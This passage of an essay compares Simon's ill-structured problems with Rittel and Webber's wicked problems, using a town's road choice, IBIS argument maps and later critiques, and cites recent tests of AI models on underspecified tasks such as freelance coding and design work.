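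One of Roitblat's examples is a set of visual puzzles that Bongard published in 1970. Each puzzle shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver has to say what the drawings in one group share that those in the other lack. The answer could be almost any visual idea. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev adapted the puzzles for a neural network, which he had trained on a million images made from 24 basic shapes. The network saw five drawings from each group and only had to choose which of two other drawings belonged with the first group. It did passably well, but Roitblat attributed most of the intelligence to Kharagorgiev, who had turned an open question into a choice between two pictures.

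Some of Roitblat's argument is out of date. He wrote that current models could not solve a problem that required a new insight unless someone had already published the answer. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 found a proof that nobody had published. But the Clay Institute had already stated that problem exactly, so the proof is weak evidence of whether a machine can supply the structure itself, and loosely specified work is a better test.

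Machines showed little sign of this ability when Roitblat wrote. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) describes an experiment in which people looked for new ways to frame social problems such as ageing and conflicting preferences, some with the help of a language model. There was no evidence that the model helped. Models have improved a great deal since then.

In June 2026 the writer Ethan Mollick asked Anthropic's Claude Fable for a version of the popular card game Balatro, "but for the game of coin flips". After a couple of follow-ups such as "make it better", he had a working game that he found quite fun (Mollick, 2026, *What it feels like to work with Mythos*). In November he asked the newer Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, something with "a visceral impact on people". On its first attempt, it produced a video with a twist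 ending. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) credits the result with creativity and judgment.

Nobody had turned these requests into well-structured problems beforehand. The model chose the rules of the coin game and the twist in the video, much as Simon's architect decides whatever the client has not mentioned. People therefore did much less of the work than in Roitblat's examples. Still, Mollick judged the results, and without information about people, a model would have had little basis for predicting what might have a visceral impact on them.

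Paid work gives a better measure of how much a model can fill in without help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 programming tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An AI agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, which is another AI agent with the full list of requirements. Then it writes the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every one of a set of acceptance tests. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models and completed 67 of the 100 tasks. For two weaker models, the researchers also varied how much the agent could find out:

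| Tasks completed out of 100 | No contact with the client | After questioning the client | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Without the client, the models had only the request, the attached files and their knowledge of software, and they nearly always failed. The scores of 5 and 6 probably understate their ability, because the tests require particular forms of input and output that nobody could guess. A real client might have accepted a program that the tests rejected. Even so, the large gain from asking questions suggests that much of the missing structure was in the client's list, not in general knowledge about software.

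The models did not always request the information they lacked or interpret the client's answers correctly. For Luna, questioning the client closed 62% of the gap between having no contact with the client and having the full requirements. The figure for Flash was 52%. When the researchers asked the agents about initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, the agents still answered wrongly on about 3% to 6% of them, depending on which of the nine models was used.

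An agent that doesn't ask for missing requirements may guess them. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents harmless but incomplete instructions for managing computer systems, and found that the gaps mainly led the agents to guess rather than fail. This is unsurprising under Simon's theory, because a solver with a large memory can nearly always recall some requirement to fill a gap, whether or not it's what the client has in mind.

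AI also did much of the formalizing for SWE-Clar. GPT-6 Astra read the conversations between the original clients and freelancers and picked out the important requirements, including some it had to infer from context. It then worked with people to write the acceptance tests, and two reviewers checked the tasks for consistency. This is hard to reconcile with Roitblat's view that people structure the problem and the machine takes the last few steps, because here a machine helped turn a conversation into a goal test. But it depended on the clients having said in those conversations what they wanted.

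Li and colleagues left out design work that was difficult to evaluate objectively. The research group Epoch AI included some when it tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It scored the results with a rubric (a written list of criteria) and held them to the standards it expects of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models, nor any of the four others tested, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

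Epoch could set that standard because it knew what it wanted from its staff. The simulated clients in SWE-Clar were even easier to work for, since each had a complete, fixed list of requirements. A council that wants a good park has no such list, and its residents may disagree about what the list should include.

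## What makes a problem wicked?

The park dispute concerns one empty site, but in the 1960s people in many American cities fought planners and highway engineers over much larger projects. San Francisco had adopted a map in 1951 showing ten freeways across the city. According to KQED's *What Would San Francisco Have Looked Like Without the Freeway Revolt*, builders finished two of them with little opposition, but residents then organised against the rest. In 1959 neighbourhood groups brought the city's Board of Supervisors a petition with 30,000 signatures.

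Protests like this spread to other cities and became known as the freeway revolt. *Interstates and the Cities*, a history of the revolt, describes highway builders levelling central districts where few people had cars, so that car owners from elsewhere could drive through. By the late 1960s the protesters had begun to get some of the roads postponed or cancelled. The engineers knew how to build a road that would carry the traffic, but the protesters asked whether the city should have the road at all.

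Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who both taught at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that planners had wrongly assumed they could solve social problems the way scientists solve scientific ones. They had first presented the argument in December 1969, to a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Boston. By 2020, other authors had cited the paper more than 15,000 times (Pesch and Vermaas, 2020).

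### Disappointment with the experts

Rittel and Webber thought that earlier planners and engineers had done very well with problems that nearly everyone wanted solved. Those experts had paved the streets, laid sewers and piped clean water into almost every building. Since people agreed on the goal, the experts only had to reach it cheaply. The remaining problems were harder to solve, partly because people now asked who would gain from a project and who would lose.

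Many people hoped that systems analysis would help. A systems analyst tries to consider a problem as a whole, combine everything important about it into one measure of effectiveness, and find the plan that scores highest. In *On the Planning Crisis*, a talk he gave in Germany in 1971, Rittel listed the usual steps: understand the problem, gather and analyse information, generate solutions, choose the best, carry it out, test it, and modify it if necessary. This approach had helped put people in space, but when analysts tried it on problems such as urban renewal and health care, the results were so disappointing that American agencies cut the budgets of many large projects.

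The term "wicked problem" came out of a seminar at Berkeley. Churchman (1967) credited it to Rittel in *Wicked Problems*, an editorial for *Management Science*. The editorial was the term's first appearance in the academic literature, according to Raisio, Puustinen and Vartiainen (2018). Churchman described wicked problems as ill-formulated problems of social systems, with confusing information and many clients and decision makers whose values conflict. Proposed solutions often turn out to be worse than the symptoms.

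Rittel and Webber contrasted wicked problems with "tame" ones, which have a clear mission and a recognisable solution. Their examples of tame problems were chess problems, solving an equation and working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound. A tame problem can still be very hard, as the Navier–Stokes problem was. They used "wicked" in a sense close to "malignant", "vicious" (as in a vicious circle) and "tricky" (like a leprechaun), not to mean morally bad.

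Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. These overlap a good deal, and the argument is easier to follow out of order.

### Stating the problem

First, a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Rittel explained this with a man locked in a room to solve a problem. If the problem is tame, a full description on a sheet of paper is all he needs. If the problem is whether a company should introduce a new product, he will soon need to ask what sort of product it is and which markets it is for. Someone could have written down those answers in advance. But once he has decided on five machines of a certain type, he needs to know whether the building's third floor can carry their weight. Nobody would have included that unless they had already thought of putting those machines there. To write a complete description, someone would have to think of every possible solution first,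 which would leave the man nothing to do.

Rittel and Webber wrote that "The formulation of a wicked problem is the problem!" and used poverty as their example. Poverty is partly low income, which may result from a weak economy or a lack of skills. If people lack skills, the problem extends to the schools, and someone has to find out what is wrong with them. Poor health could also be a cause, in which case the problem includes the health services. Each diagnosis suggests a remedy. Anyone who names poor mental health services as part of the problem has proposed improving them. Rittel and Webber admitted that this step is trivial, but planners who repeat it arrive at a specific plan. If the services are poor because there are too few community centres, the plan is to open more, and if the centres give poor treatment, the plan is to train their staff.

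People can also explain the same problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines what they do about it. They may blame street crime on too few police, too many police, too many guns, inadequate laws or a lack of opportunity. Suppose a city decides it has too few police and hires more, and over the next few years both arrests and offences rise. Critics can cite the extra offences as evidence that the policy failed. Supporters can cite the arrests, or say that crime would otherwise have risen faster, that criminals have moved in from elsewhere, or that the policy needs more time.

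Scientists also sometimes explain away unwelcome results, but they can often repeat an experiment under controlled conditions, whereas the city cannot go through the same years again with a smaller police force. Rittel and Webber concluded that logic does not determine which explanation is right. They added, acknowledging some exaggeration, that people tend to pick the explanation that suits their intentions.

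A related property is that every wicked problem can be a symptom of another one. Street crime might be a symptom of poverty, and poverty a symptom of bad schools. There is no natural level at which to stop. Problems at higher levels are vaguer and harder to do anything about, but a solution at a low level can make the larger problem worse. An office that computerises its paperwork may save money, for example, and then find it harder to reorganise because the new system has fixed the old arrangement in place. People inside an organisation tend to see its problems at too low a level. A police chief asked about the problems of the police will probably request better equipment.

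### Judging the result

Wicked problems have no stopping rule. A chess player knows that a puzzle is over once they find the checkmate, but a planner can always try to do better. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, or decide that a plan is good enough.

Rittel thought that even the advice to think before acting led to trouble with wicked problems. A planner who follows it tries to work out the consequences of each possible action, but every consequence has further consequences, so the planner has no logical place to stop. The planner also has no logical place to start, because working out consequences takes time and money. The planner should therefore first work out whether it is worth doing, but that takes time and money too, which raises the same question again.

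People also judge solutions to a wicked problem as good or bad, or better or worse than the alternatives, rather than as correct or incorrect. Their judgments of a freeway, for example, differ with their interests and values. Two qualified chemists who independently check a proposed chemical structure, by contrast, will normally agree on whether it is correct.

Even one judge with settled values would have difficulty judging a solution to a wicked problem, because there is no immediate or final test of it. On the day a freeway opens, anyone can measure how fast the traffic moves. Ten years later, new suburbs may have grown up along it and filled it with cars, and the shops in the old centre may have closed. Later effects like these can outweigh the earlier benefits. A full assessment would have to wait until the effects had run out, and Rittel and Webber thought that nobody could trace all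 of them through the lives of everyone affected.

### Acting on the problem

Every attempt to solve a wicked problem counts, because it has lasting effects and trying to undo it creates further wicked problems. A chess player who loses can set up the pieces and play again, but, as Rittel and Webber put it, "One cannot build a freeway to see how it works". By the time the planners learn that they chose the wrong route, the city has spent the money and the families have moved away. Children who go through an experimental curriculum carry its effects into adult life. Rittel allowed that planners could simulate the results of a plan, but only to a certain extent.

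A wicked problem such as street crime has no list of permissible moves, whereas chess has a finite set of rules. A city could disarm its police, on the theory that criminals are less likely to shoot unarmed officers. It could repeal the law against marijuana, or even the one against stealing cars, which would reduce crime by changing what counts as a crime. It could give free goods to would-be thieves. Rittel and Webber made some of these suggestions deliberately absurd, but nothing in the statement of the problem rules them out, so somebody has to judge which are worth considering and when to stop looking for more.

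Past successes are only a limited guide, because every wicked problem is "essentially unique". The same method can solve every quadratic equation, but San Francisco's subway solution could serve another city badly, even one with much the same layout, if people there live in different places or travel at different times. That city's planners can still learn from San Francisco, but a difference they have not noticed could matter more than all the similarities.

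The last property, which concerns the planner more than the problem, is that planners have "no right to be wrong". Scientists do not blame a colleague for proposing a hypothesis that later proves false, as long as the colleague followed the rules, because finding false hypotheses is part of their work. Planners, however, are trying to improve the places where people live, and those people have to put up with the planners' mistakes.

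### The wicked part of an optimization model

A town might try to avoid much of this by choosing its road with a mathematical model. An optimization model needs a solution space, which is the set of plans to consider, as well as constraints that exclude some plans and a measure of performance that scores each remaining plan. Once all three are specified, a computer can search for the best plan.

Suppose that a town wants a new road to take lorries off its main street. A route through the town would cost $60 million to build and require the demolition of 200 homes. A route around it would cost $90 million and require the demolition of 10. The analyst decides to minimise the construction cost plus an amount *w* for each home lost. In millions of dollars, the totals are

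through the town: 60 + 200*w*

around the town: 90 + 10*w*

If *w* is $120,000, a typical price for a house there, the route through the town comes to $84 million and the route around it to $91.2 million, so the model selects the route through the town. Some residents object that the price of a house leaves out a family's loss of its neighbours and perhaps its school. If the analyst raises *w* to $250,000, the totals become $110 million and $92.5 million, and the model selects the route around the town. The totals are equal when 190*w* = $30 million, which makes *w* about $158,000 per home.

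The arithmetic is tame, but choosing *w* and deciding to compare only these two routes are not. The solution space excludes, for example, a ban on lorries on the main street, which a resident might prefer. Rittel and Webber wrote that setting up the solution space and its constraints, and constructing the measure of performance, "is the wicked part of the problem", and very likely more essential than the search that follows. In their view, operations research, the use of mathematical models to guide decisions, could therefore begin only after someone had made the most important choices.

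Rittel argued that constraints are no more objective than a value for *w*, even though many of them seem to come from the physical world. He imagined a company that carries prefabricated parts of buildings by truck. The lowest underpass in the area appears to limit the height of the parts, but the company could pay to raise the bridge or carry tall parts over it by helicopter. If the company accepts the limit, it is deciding to leave the bridge alone. Rittel extended the point to building codes in *The Reasoning of Designers*, from the late 1980s. Some architects treat the code as fixed, while others ask for an exception.

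### Taming a problem too early

Rittel and Webber held that it is "morally objectionable" for a planner to treat a wicked problem as tame, to tame one prematurely, or to refuse to recognise that social problems are wicked. This is a stronger charge than incompetence, and they gave little support for it. Churchman's earlier editorial supplies a reason.

He was writing for management scientists, who often carve off a manageable piece of a wicked problem, solve it, and leave the rest to a manager. He said this tames only the problem's growl, so that it "no longer shows its teeth before it bites". This is harmful because it deceives people into thinking that something dangerous is safe. If the town's analyst announces that the route through the town is optimal, the 200 families may suppose that the matter was settled scientifically, when the analyst settled it by using the price of a house.

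The analyst could reply that the report states the value of *w* openly. Churchman doubted that this was enough, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that most of the problem is under control, even when the report includes caveats. He asked whether analysts had done their duty once they had protected themselves legally, or whether they should try to reach a deep, mutual understanding with the manager about the parts they had left untamed.

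Churchman also proposed a stricter principle, that it is wrong to tame part of a wicked problem without taming the whole. Taken literally, this would forbid almost everything a planner does, including checking whether a park's drains can cope with heavy rain. He knew that many management scientists would find the principle ridiculous, since nobody can tame the whole.

The word "prematurely" makes Rittel and Webber's version easier to put into practice, because it implies that a planner may tame a problem at some point. Planners have to do so eventually, since a town can't build a road until it settles on a route. Rittel and Webber did not say when that point comes, but the method they recommended suggests that taming is premature until the people the plan affects have had a chance to dispute the options and the measure.

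### Many judges and no rule

As for who should choose *w*, Rittel and Webber argued that many people are equally entitled to judge a plan, and none of them has the power to set a rule that determines whether it is correct. They observed that American society was becoming more varied, with thousands of groups holding different values, so a plan that solved a problem for one group could create a problem for another.

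By 1973, even goals that had seemed uncontroversial were losing support. A few years earlier, nearly all Americans had agreed on full employment, high productivity and plenty of consumer goods, because everyone would benefit. But people who worried about polluted air and rivers were now wary of more manufacturing, and some young people who had grown up with the goods no longer wanted them.

Rittel and Webber considered several ways to settle such disagreements. Social science had found no objective, non-partisan measure of everyone's combined welfare that economists could use to choose the best plan. Air pollution had shown that people's individual choices do not necessarily add up to a good result for everyone. Offering more variety to suit different tastes works well enough for restaurants, but it cannot settle whether a road should go through a town or around it.

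The town could instead leave the decision to experts, who might explain their reasons more clearly than politicians would. But Rittel and Webber saw no guarantee of a better result, because the experts would still be relying on values and so would be acting politically themselves.

Voting also depends on a judgment about values. Rittel imagined a planner who reasons that the city should have a freeway because 58% of the population want one. The planner assumes, without saying so, that everyone should get what the majority say they want. That may be a good principle, but it does not follow from the poll. Majority votes also don't always produce a consistent ranking, as the example of the three residents and their park plans showed.

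Somebody usually has the legal power to decide, but that power does not settle whether the decision is a good one. If a council votes to build the road around the town, residents who opposed the route can accept that the council acted properly and still believe that it made a mistake.

The argument also depends on the fact that people have no theory that identifies the best state of society. A philosopher who believes that moral questions have right answers could say that one of the routes is better whether or not people agree. Rittel and Webber did not refute this view, but a planner would still need a way to find the right answer and convince the people who preferred the other route.

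### Planning as argument

Their alternative was to treat planning as a process of argument. The participants gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution by making judgments and criticising them, and they start solving the problem before they have finished defining it. Rittel called this the "second generation" of systems analysis, to distinguish it from the earlier step-by-step approach, which had proved disappointing.

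Rittel gave two reasons for including the people whom a plan affects. The first is that they know things the planner does not. A degree or an official position doesn't make anyone the best judge of a wicked problem, so Rittel spoke of a "symmetry of ignorance" among the participants. The second is that people dislike being "planned at". In American urban renewal projects, residents had rebelled against perfectly habitable buildings because officials had imposed them. The planner's job is to help people work out what their problems are. Rittel compared this to the work of a midwife or a teacher, rather than that of a doctor who prescribes a treatment.

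The participants should explain the reasons for their judgments to one another. They may still disagree, though Rittel hoped that explaining would make agreement more likely. Someone who opposes the route around the town may come to understand why the 200 families want it and still oppose it. But explaining a judgment lets others raise doubts about it and helps the group find the disagreements that matter most. When people let others plan for them, these explanations can also help them keep some control over the planning.

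Rittel thought that careful argument requires more personal judgment rather than replacing it. Suppose a resident doubts her first impression that the route around the town is better, so she judges its cost, safety and noise separately. She is then unsure about the noise, so she considers day and night separately. At some point she has to stop dividing and simply judge how bad each part is. She also has to decide how much each part matters, so she now makes several judgments instead of the one spontaneous judgment she started with.

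Rittel said that a computer might help people generate ideas but could not help narrow them down, because that requires judgment. In generate-and-test terms, it could produce candidates but not test them. Language models can now do the narrowing in the simplest sense, because they can rank a set of road plans and give reasons for the ranking. On Rittel's view of planning, though, the ranking would be one more opinion for the people who will have to live near the road to argue about.

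### A map of the arguments about a road

Arguments about a large project soon become hard to follow, so Rittel and his colleague Werner Kunz devised a method for recording them, the issue-based information system (IBIS). Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991) explain in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* that people can use IBIS with or without a computer. In IBIS, an issue is a question that the participants debate, positions are the proposed answers, and arguments are the reasons for and against a position. The participants resolve an issue by deciding which positions to accept or reject.

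Here is part of what the town might record about its road.

| Issue | Position | Argument for | Argument against | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How should the town get lorries off the main street? | Build a new road | Lorries pass the school all day | A new road may attract more traffic | Accepted |
| | Ban lorries | It costs very little | The shops need deliveries | Rejected |
| 2. Where should the road go? | Through the town | It costs $30 million less | It destroys 200 homes | Rejected |
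| | Around the town | It destroys only 10 homes | It cuts through a wood | Accepted |
| 3. What should the town do about the wood? | Move the road 400 metres north | This spares the oldest trees | It takes a farmer's best field | Open |
| | Plant another wood | The town already owns some land | The trees will take decades to grow | Open |

The participants also record how the issues are connected. In the original system, they could mark one issue as more general than another, similar to it, or its "logical successor". Issue 2, for example, is the logical successor of issue 1. Issue 3 came up because of an argument against one of the positions in issue 2. Arguments can also answer other arguments. A resident who favours a ban on lorries could reply to the point about deliveries that the shops could take them before eight in the morning.

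The map doesn't calculate the resolutions. It includes the 200 homes and the $30 million but no way to weigh one against the other, so the participants or the council still have to decide which matters more. Its advantage over the optimization model is that anyone can see what the decision depended on. Noble and Rittel (1988), in *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design*, describe this as making the process transparent, so that observers as well as participants can trace how it led to a decision. They also expected that involving more people early on would reveal difficulties the designer had missed. Someone might also argue that the stated problem was only a symptom. A resident could ask, for example, why so many lorries come through the town.

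Between 1970 and 1980, several institutions tried IBIS, including the United Nations, the West German parliament and the Commission of the European Communities. Fischer and colleagues report that none of these systems got past the pilot stage, because they somehow didn't support the intended work well enough.

Raymond McCall, one of those colleagues, thought the method left out too much. It could not record that one issue's answer depended on another's. If the town changed its mind and banned lorries, issues 2 and 3 might no longer need an answer, but the map would not show this. The method also omitted questions that nobody disputed, such as how wide a lorry is, even though their answers could affect the design. McCall developed a version that included both these questions and the dependencies between issues. An American physician used it, with software, to write 500 pages on health care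 policy in eleven weeks.

But the physician's only task was to produce the record. For people trying to design something, keeping one was a lot of extra work. In an informal trial in 1985, McCall asked two classes of students to record their reasoning while they designed a shopping centre. They did so until they began to draw the buildings in detail, and then it became practically impossible to get them to continue. The same thing happened in another informal trial, a housing project taught by a different architect, where the students keeping the record did not know what McCall was looking for.

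In a later method, Dialogue Mapping, people build an IBIS map together during a meeting so that everyone can see the issues and positions as they come up. CogNexus, the institute that developed the method, lists whether to route a new highway through a city or around it as one example of a wicked problem.

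## Is a wicked problem a different kind of thing from an ill-structured one?

Policy analysts often treat the two terms as near-synonyms. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, introduces one set of methods for problems that are "ill-defined, ill-structured, or wicked". This is understandable, since Simon's paper and Rittel and Webber's both came out in 1973 and both describe people who start work without a goal test or a list of possible answers. But Simon did not cite Rittel or Webber, and he expected the methods that worked on puzzles and games to extend to ill-structured problems, whereas Rittel and Webber thought a scientific approach to social problems was bound to fail.

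Both sides could be right if wicked problems have a difficulty that some ill-structured problems lack. If they don't, more memory and faster computers should eventually help a town choose a road, just as they have helped chess programs choose a move.

### The two lists side by side

This table matches Rittel and Webber's ten properties with the nearest of Simon's six conditions for a well-structured problem.

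| Property of a wicked problem | Nearest condition that it violates | What the property adds |
|---|---|---|
| No definitive formulation | States and knowledge fit in a problem space | Little |
| No list of solutions or moves | States and moves fit in a problem space | Little |
| No stopping rule | A definite goal test | Little |
| No immediate or final test | A definite goal test; accuracy about the world | Little |
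| A symptom of another problem | States fit in a problem space | People disagree about which level to work on |
| Many possible explanations | Accuracy about the world | People pick the explanation that suits them |
| Good or bad, not correct or incorrect | A definite goal test | Rival judges |
| Essentially unique | None | Past solutions may not carry over |
| Every attempt counts | None | Lasting effects on other people |
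| No right to be wrong | None | The planner's liability |

For the entries marked "little" in the table, Simon's architect faces much the same difficulty as Rittel's man in the locked room, since neither can get a complete description of the problem in advance. The architect also has no natural stopping point and cannot fully predict how the finished building will behave.

It is harder to say whether having many explanations sets wicked problems apart from ill-structured ones. Simon thought that problem solvers see the world only through their preconceptions. They tend to fit new information into categories they already have, and so keep the formulation they started with. That could explain why a police chief blames crime on a shortage of police equipment. Rittel and Webber instead trace the choice of explanation to what people already want to do. Better information might correct the police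 chief's preconceptions, but it would do less to settle a disagreement between two officials who have both read the crime figures correctly, when one wants to hire police and the other wants to fund schools.

Uniqueness has no counterpart among the six conditions because they describe one problem at a time and don't cover whether a method that solves one problem will solve the next. Newell's account comes closer to covering it, because it defines ill-structured problems as those for which only weak methods are available. If cities differ in ways that matter and that nobody can list, planners will never build up a strong method for choosing roads.

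This leaves irreversible effects, liability and rival judges. Simon noted that a chess player cannot take back a real move, but this mattered to him because it forced the player to recalculate. Rittel and Webber were concerned about the people who have to live with a planner's decisions, who have no counterpart in chess.

### Two verdicts on chess

The two papers seem to contradict each other on only one example, chess. Simon called playing a whole game ill structured, while Rittel and Webber called chess tame.

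Simon asked a different question about chess than Rittel and Webber did. He was concerned that the player has no practicable way to find the best move. Checkmate is indisputable, which is what mattered to Rittel and Webber, who asked whether people could dispute the result.

The town's road shows the reverse combination. Once the analyst had fixed *w*, the amount added to the cost for each home lost, choosing between the two routes was as well structured as a problem can be. Residents could still reject the answer because they disagreed with *w*.

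Someone defending Simon could reply that the town's original problem had no definite goal test until the analyst invented one, so it simply failed his first condition. But suppose that three residents have each settled on a value for a lost home. For the same two routes, their totals in millions of dollars are:

| Value of each lost home | Through the town | Around the town | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
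| $50,000 | 70 | 90.5 | Through |
| $120,000 | 84 | 91.2 | Through |
| $250,000 | 110 | 92.5 | Around |

Each of these residents has a definite, mechanical goal test, but the town's three tests conflict. An architect who lacks a test can look for one in memory, in a handbook or in conversation with the client. The residents cannot settle whose test should count by looking up more facts about roads. In his first condition, Simon requires a definite criterion but does not specify whose it should be.

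His examples made this easy to miss. The house has one client, and the composer has mainly himself to please. The battleship is the hardest case, since many departments had conflicting requirements for it. But they all served the same navy, and the Board could approve a single design on the navy's behalf. Residents who lose their homes to a road and the drivers who will use it do not serve the same organisation.

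### Simon on planning without final goals

Simon later took up social planning in a chapter he added to the second edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1981). He asked who the planner's client is, how far ahead a planner should look, and whether planning needs final goals.

One of Simon's examples was the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the aid programme to rebuild western Europe after the Second World War. When the agency began work in 1948, people had several ideas of what it was for. It could screen lists of goods to ship, try to close Europe's trade deficit, or push European countries to cooperate with one another. Each idea implied a different kind of organisation with different staff. Simon concluded that the agency needed the correct idea less than it needed one that everyone could understand and act on. This is close to Rittel and Webber's claim that formulating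 a wicked problem is the problem, although Simon did not conclude that the agency was stuck.

He also argued that final goals make little sense for planners, because nobody can see far enough ahead, and that planners really set the starting conditions for whoever acts next. He compared this to painting in oils, where each new patch of colour suggests something the painter had not intended to do. In the rebuilding of central Pittsburgh, each completed stage likewise gave the planners a new situation to design for, so he thought it irrelevant whether the later stages matched the original plan.

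Planners should therefore leave their successors as many options as they can and avoid irreversible commitments. The town could buy a strip of farmland for a future road, rent it to the farmer in the meantime, and sell it if traffic falls. If it demolished 200 houses for the road instead, it could not undo that decision so easily.

By 1981, then, Simon was treating two of Rittel and Webber's themes, irreversible effects and the lack of a final test, as normal features of planning. His advice is less helpful when people disagree about how to judge a plan. A painter who changes direction halfway through has only one person to convince. Keeping options open may also harm one group more than another. While the town waits to see what happens to the traffic, lorries still pass the school every day, and the parents may not see waiting as neutral. Asking who the client is, as Simon does, at least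 gives planners a reason to consider the parents, which none of his six conditions did.

### Do scientists have wicked problems too?

Rittel and Webber contrasted planning with science, so critics have tried to show that scientists face the same difficulties. Robert Farrell and Cliff Hooker made the most systematic attempt in *Design, Science and Wicked Problems* (2013). They traced all ten properties to three sources: people have limited minds, the systems they deal with are complex, and their problems involve norms, meaning standards of what is worth achieving. Scientists have to cope with all three, so Farrell and Hooker concluded that wickedness cannot distinguish design from science.

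An ecologist who wants to know why a lake is dying cannot list every possible cause, and her funding will run out before she has measured everything she could. She also cannot rerun the lake's last thirty years without the fertiliser. If a simple theory misses a few of her measurements and a complicated one fits them all, she has to decide how much simplicity is worth, which she cannot work out from the measurements.

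Farrell and Hooker had already claimed in a 2012 paper that science and design "are not different in kind", and had challenged anyone who disagreed to say why. *Science and design* responded that their arguments were unconvincing and defended the usual view that science and design are distinct but related. The same critics closed the dispute in *Science and design revisited*, which focused less on who had been right than on where the two sides had misunderstood each other.

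That exchange concerned the earlier paper, so it does not settle the argument about the ten properties. A better reply is that problems with the same sources can still differ greatly in how wicked they are. Ecologists with rival theories of the lake mostly accept the same measurements as evidence, and they can leave the question open for another decade. But the town beside the lake has to decide this spring whether to ban the fertiliser. The ban will hurt the farmers and benefit the anglers, and neither group has to accept the other's idea of a good result.

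Two of Farrell and Hooker's three sources of wickedness, limited minds and complex systems, account for most of what Simon described. The third, norms, accounts for much of what he left out, because people can hold different norms. Farrell and Hooker's analysis therefore counts against using wickedness to distinguish one profession from another, but it gives no reason to think that "wicked" and "ill structured" mean the same thing.

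In *Problematizing "Wickedness"* (2019), Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe proposed abandoning the concept of wicked problems. In their view, the contrast between tame and wicked problems depends on a false picture of science, in which scientists receive clear problems and return definite answers. They preferred to say that all policy problems are more or less problematic, depending on the distance between the people inquiring into them.

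Rittel and Webber's critics were right about the picture of science. Even in mathematics, where a computer has now checked the Navier–Stokes proof, Tao still wanted to know how well mathematicians had understood the result. If scientists do not work step by step from a clear problem, the planners of the 1960s were copying a method that scientists themselves did not use, which undermines part of Rittel and Webber's explanation of why planning went wrong.

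This criticism does less damage to the contrast between tame and wicked problems. Rittel and Webber's examples of tame problems were narrow ones, such as solving an equation, and the factors of 8051 don't depend on anyone's view of science. If research is messier than Rittel and Webber supposed, some scientific problems are less tame than they thought. The equation and the freeway would still be far apart on Turnbull and Hoppe's own measure, the distance between people.

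### More and less wicked

A more common criticism is that people use "wicked" as if it were all or nothing. John Alford and Brian Head made this criticism in *Wicked and Less Wicked Problems* (2017) and proposed a grid with two scales of difficulty. One scale runs from cases where both the problem and the solution are clear, to those where only the problem is clear, to those where neither is. The other runs from cases where the people involved cooperate, to those where each holds only some of the relevant knowledge, to those where their values or interests conflict. Three steps on each scale make nine types of problem, from tame to "very wicked".

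The grid separates cases that a single label groups together. The navy's departments each held part of the knowledge needed for a battleship, which puts them in the middle of the second scale. The freeway's opponents belong at the far end. But there was little doubt about how to build a freeway, so that dispute could score low for unclear solutions and high for conflict.

Defenders of the original concept might worry that rating wickedness on a scale weakens the concept's warning. Churchman warned against making a wicked problem look safer than it is, and an analyst could now do that by calling one "only moderately wicked". But the label "wicked" can also do harm if a council takes it to mean that nothing will work and stops looking for a cheaper road.

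A cheaper road can make the town's problem less wicked. If engineers find a way to build the route around the town for $65 million instead of $90 million, the three residents' totals for it fall to 65.5, 66.2 and 67.5, while their totals for the route through the town stay at 70, 84 and 110. All three then prefer to go around. They still disagree as much about the value of a home, but the disagreement no longer affects the decision. So how wicked a problem is depends partly on what options people have found, and finding options is ordinary technical work.

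The political scientist B. Guy Peters argued in 2017 that many problems called "wicked" would not meet a strict definition. He and Matthew Tarpey then surveyed policy experts for *Are Wicked Problems Really So Wicked?* (2019) and found that few if any of the problems usually called wicked fit the full definition.

This is good evidence that the label is applied too widely. It is weaker evidence about the problems themselves, because the survey measured how experts perceive them. Someone who has worked on housing policy for twenty years has probably settled on a formulation of the problem, and may no longer notice that other people have different ones. Rittel and Webber also offered the ten properties as a description of planning problems without saying how many of them a problem needs, and a problem with only seven could still cause a planner a lot of trouble.

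Many people who use the concept of a wicked problem think of wickedness as a matter of degree. Hou, Li and Song reviewed 800 publications on wicked problems. According to their review, quoted in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), most authors hold that such problems have several characteristics, each of which can range from docile to intractable.

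Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, uses a simpler grid, adapted from earlier work by Matthijs Hisschemöller and the same Robert Hoppe who wanted to abandon the word "wicked". Its two scales measure how well people understand the causes and how much they agree on the aims. The examples all involve AI.

| | People agree on the aims | People disagree on the aims |
|---|---|---|
| Causes well understood | Turning wind turbines to get the most energy | Using cameras to catch poachers |
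| Causes poorly understood | Predicting how a coral reef will respond to restoration | Managing farms with AI |

The cameras work as intended, but they also photograph people who live near the wildlife, and the authorities can use the pictures to watch them or to punish them for hunting for food. Nearly everyone wants the reef to recover, but a model trained on past conditions may fail in a warmer sea. Farming combines both difficulties. Nobody knows what decades of AI-managed farming would do to the soil or to the number of small farms, and an agricultural company may welcome changes that would drive a smallholder off the land.

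The left column roughly covers the kind of problem Simon described. A solver who moves from the turbines to the reef needs more knowledge, more computation or better feedback from the world. With the cameras, the solver also faces people who reject the test, and they may reject it even if the system works perfectly.

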